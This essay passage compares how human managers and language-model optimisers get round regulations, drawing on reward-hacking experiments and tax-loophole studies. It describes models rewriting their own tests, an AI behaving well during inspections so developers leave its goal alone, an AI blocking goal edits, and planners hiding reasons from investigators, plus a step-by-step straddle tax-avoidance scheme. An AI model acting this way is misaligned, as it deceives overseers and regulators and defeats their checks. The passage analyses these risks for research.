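A more lasting difference is that managers can make fewer attempts than learned optimisers. A manager who tries a bad fee loses customers, and even the large British insurers added only about two products each. An industry makes many more attempts than any one firm, and its members copy what works. But Qwen wrote 60 plans in a standard run, and its failures used up only computing time.

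A learned optimiser needs a simulator or an automatic scorer to test many strategies without losing sales, because a pricing agent that experiments on real shoppers loses sales just as a manager does. A more capable agent would probably need fewer attempts because it could rule out bad ideas by reasoning, but it could still run thousands of copies of itself against a simulated market. We should expect the difference between managers and learned optimisers to grow.

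The experiments also give the rule-maker an unrealistic advantage in speed, since in SocioHack a new patch could arrive after every round. Kane argued that bank managers adapted faster than the agencies that supervised them, and that the gap widened when technology changed quickly. If a regulator took two years to amend a rule, an optimiser would have far longer to explore each version than Qwen had.

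### Acting early and changing back

Bread raised its card rates before the late-fee limit was due to start, and Indian drug makers seem to have raised the price of metformin before officials calculated the ceiling. A refitted insurance model can't respond to a rule in advance like this, because it is fitted to past claims, which don't reflect future rules. The language models in the patching experiments couldn't either, because each answer was rewarded under the rules in force at the time.

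This difference depends on how researchers train today's systems. If a training task covered the months before a rule took effect as well as the months after, a model that prepared early would earn more, and training would reinforce that behaviour. A model that had read about an approaching rule might also prepare for it without such training.

Managers and learned systems also behaved differently when a restriction disappeared. Synchrony and Bread kept their higher rates, while the coding model soon went back to cheating. The difference probably came from what each substitute earned rather than from whether a person or a machine chose it.

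The deposit ceilings led to a similar outcome. Kane thought the new institutions would survive only if banks stayed restricted, yet money market funds outlived the ceilings by decades. Once someone has built a substitute that customers like, it may last after the original restriction is gone. A planning agent would have the same reason to keep the substitute.

A learned system that stopped using a tactic because of a penalty may keep avoiding it after the penalty is gone if nobody retrains the system, because its parameters haven't changed. A manager who reads that a court has struck down a rule can respond the same day. A language model could do the same if someone gave it the news and it understood what had changed.

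### Changing the rule

Firms can challenge a rule. DoorDash and Uber sued over New York's tipping rule, and Indian drug companies won a ruling that limited future price ceilings. Firms can also sometimes choose which rules apply to them. Kane counted as many as 120 combinations of charter and supervising authority open to an American deposit institution in 1984.

Kane also describes a less obvious method, in which an industry relieves the political pressure for a law by making voluntary gestures that it can drop later. He calls these gestures placebos. In September 1974, for example, a council of leading bankers published voluntary guidelines on lending. The following year, bankers and the Federal Reserve lobbied to defeat a bill that would have written the guidelines' criteria into law. By February 1976 the Federal Reserve's chairman was describing the guidelines against speculative lending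 as "dormant".

Qwen had no comparable option in SocioHack, where patches accumulated and arguing could not get one withdrawn. The models that rewrote their own tests changed the rules in a sense, but they did so by tampering with a file rather than by argument.

A capable AI planner would arguably anticipate rules and lobby against them, as managers do. If so, most of the differences in timing and influence apply to weak optimisers rather than to learned optimisers in general. Yudkowsky's story assumes something like this, since his AI eventually becomes able to stop people from editing its goal. Arbital adds that the story might still end safely if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, let them change its goal and never hid its intentions, but advises against relying on this.

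An AI that behaved well during inspections so that its developers would leave its goal alone would be doing much the same thing as the bankers did in 1974. It would need to understand its developers and care about what happened after the inspection, which is far more than the models in the patching experiments needed to do. But learning from data doesn't rule this out. An agent deployed by a company could also write the company's submissions to regulators.

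### Reasons to hold back

Managers sometimes leave a profitable loophole unused. One reason is reputation. Indian drug makers, for example, would have risked their export business by lowering quality. Another reason is fear of stricter rules. In 1974 some American firms planned to issue notes that investors could cash in every six months, which would have competed with savings accounts. After Congress threatened to act, the issuers suspended the right to cash in the notes for the first two years.

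Fear of a stricter rule restrains companies less when each decides alone. Suppose a new fee would earn a company $2 million, and a ban on such fees would cost it $10 million. If introducing the fee raises the chance of a ban by 5 percentage points, the company expects to lose only $500,000 from that added risk, so it will introduce the fee. If every company reasons this way, the ban may become nearly certain. Trade bodies therefore have a reason to organise voluntary restraint, even when no member would hold back on its own.

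A planning agent could make the same calculation if its goal covered the later years when a ban would hurt it. Today's training runs usually give it no reason to, because a model rewarded for each answer separately loses no reward when one answer provokes a stricter rule for the next.

Respect for a rule's purpose is harder to compare. Some managers comply because they think tenants or patients deserve protection. A fitted insurance model has no such motive, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about why rules exist, and developers train it to follow people's intentions. The best reply to the argument about capable planners is that the training that teaches a system to understand regulators may also teach it to respect their aims.

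The evidence for that reply is mixed. Qwen's refusals suggest that it had learned some tendency to avoid hacking the rules, but this tendency rarely appeared when researchers asked only for a high score. Liu and colleagues also report that asking a model to criticise its own strategies often closed only the shallow exploits and left the underlying mechanism in place.

Arbital argues that people can label examples as "not the kind of X we mean", but the labels are unlikely to cover every way of going wrong, so new failures appear as the options expand. This argument applies less neatly to a language model that can already explain a rule's purpose in its own words. The greater worry with such a model is that it won't act on the explanation when a reward favours something else. The same worry applies to many managers, but a manager's scruples come from outside her job, while a company's engineers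 can unintentionally train away a model's scruples.

### What an investigator could find

Managers often leave records of their intentions, such as committee minutes or the remarks Bread's executives made to investors. A refitted insurance model has no motive for an investigator to find, so the investigator can only test what the model does.

Language models fall somewhere between managers and learned optimisers. Qwen's plans describe the loophole but may not show why training favoured it. The written plans of Garra's agents gave no clear sign of the hidden damages that had lowered their prices.

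A planner that understood investigators could keep its reasons out of its notes, as a careful manager can. Hidden reasons matter less under some legal tests, such as the one for indirect discrimination, because those tests depend on effects.

### Managers who search with models

A company can use both managers and models by having a program generate ways around a rule and letting its staff pick one. Two studies of tax law test how well this might work, and both sets of researchers hope governments will use the technique to find loopholes first.

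In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) turned selected laws from several countries into code and built a program to search for profitable ways of arranging a multinational company. The company starts as an American parent that owns a patent. The program can create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it once. Sales in each country are fixed, so equivalent structures would all earn roughly the same if tax law treated them alike.

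Profits fell in sharp steps from one group of structures to the next. Structures in the most profitable group applied each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. A second program looked for what the profitable structures had in common. It recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. In this scheme, an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the other companies.

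These groups suggest how the two readings of "nearest" could differ. If lawmakers banned only the best structure, the company could move to a similar one in the same group, but if they closed the Dutch provisions, it would probably have to drop to the next group, which relied more on an EU directive about interest and royalties. Fratrič and colleagues don't report a search after either kind of ban, although their program seems well suited to running one.

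The discovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose laws that they knew contained the scheme and had to supply the program's options, which were limited to three kinds of action. They used language models only to translate descriptions of companies and tax rules into code, and even the larger models weren't reliable enough at this.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, had language models write tax strategies. They collected 36 known American strategies, mostly from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. For each one, they gave the model the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but none of the steps. A tax expert graded the results. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies that fully worked, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced 7.

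One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of investments in which one half gains whatever the other loses, held in a fund that passes its gains and losses to its members. Here is how it works with invented figures:

1. A taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund sells the losing half at a loss of $100, and $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
2. The other members put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10%.
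3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning half for a gain of $100. Only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer can report a net loss of $80, although the fund as a whole has lost nothing. Congress had already restricted straddles, but the strategy avoids those restrictions because the fund sells both halves in the same year. This is quite close to a nearest unblocked strategy. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no earlier record of the strategy and say it differs substantially from the closest known one. However, the model had a starting point, because its instructions included the laws behind an existing scheme that also combined straddles with this type of fund.

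Models were much worse at telling good strategies from bad. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 known strategies so that the strategy would certainly fail. OpenAI's o3 still judged 12 of them potentially viable, Gemini 2.5 judged 14 and Claude 4 judged 20. The models' grades for complete strategies also agreed poorly with an expert's.

A company would therefore need lawyers to check the output, and many tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. If each check took three hours, finding a working strategy with o1-preview would cost about $10,000, which is very little for a large taxpayer. The two models that wrote complete strategies date from 2024, so a company today could probably do better.

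Neither study involves a price cap, but a card company could give a model the same kinds of input: a fee rule, its current charges and an income target. The model would quickly generate many possible workarounds, while the managers could launch the product, judge the risk to the company's reputation and lobby against the next rule. A regulator could use the same kind of search to find loopholes in a draft rule. English letting agents told Parliament which loophole they planned to use, and a model might give similar warning when an industry doesn't reveal its plans.

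Intent is also harder to establish when a manager uses a model. A manager who asks the model to find a gap in a rule leaves a record of that request. One who asks only for the most profitable lawful pricing plan may still get a loophole, as Qwen's plans suggest, and can truthfully say she never asked for one. The plans she rejected would reveal more than her request, especially if the model had estimated their profits. They would show whether she passed over a profitable plan that respected the rule's purpose, and whether she chose the plan most similar to the old practice or the most profitable one.
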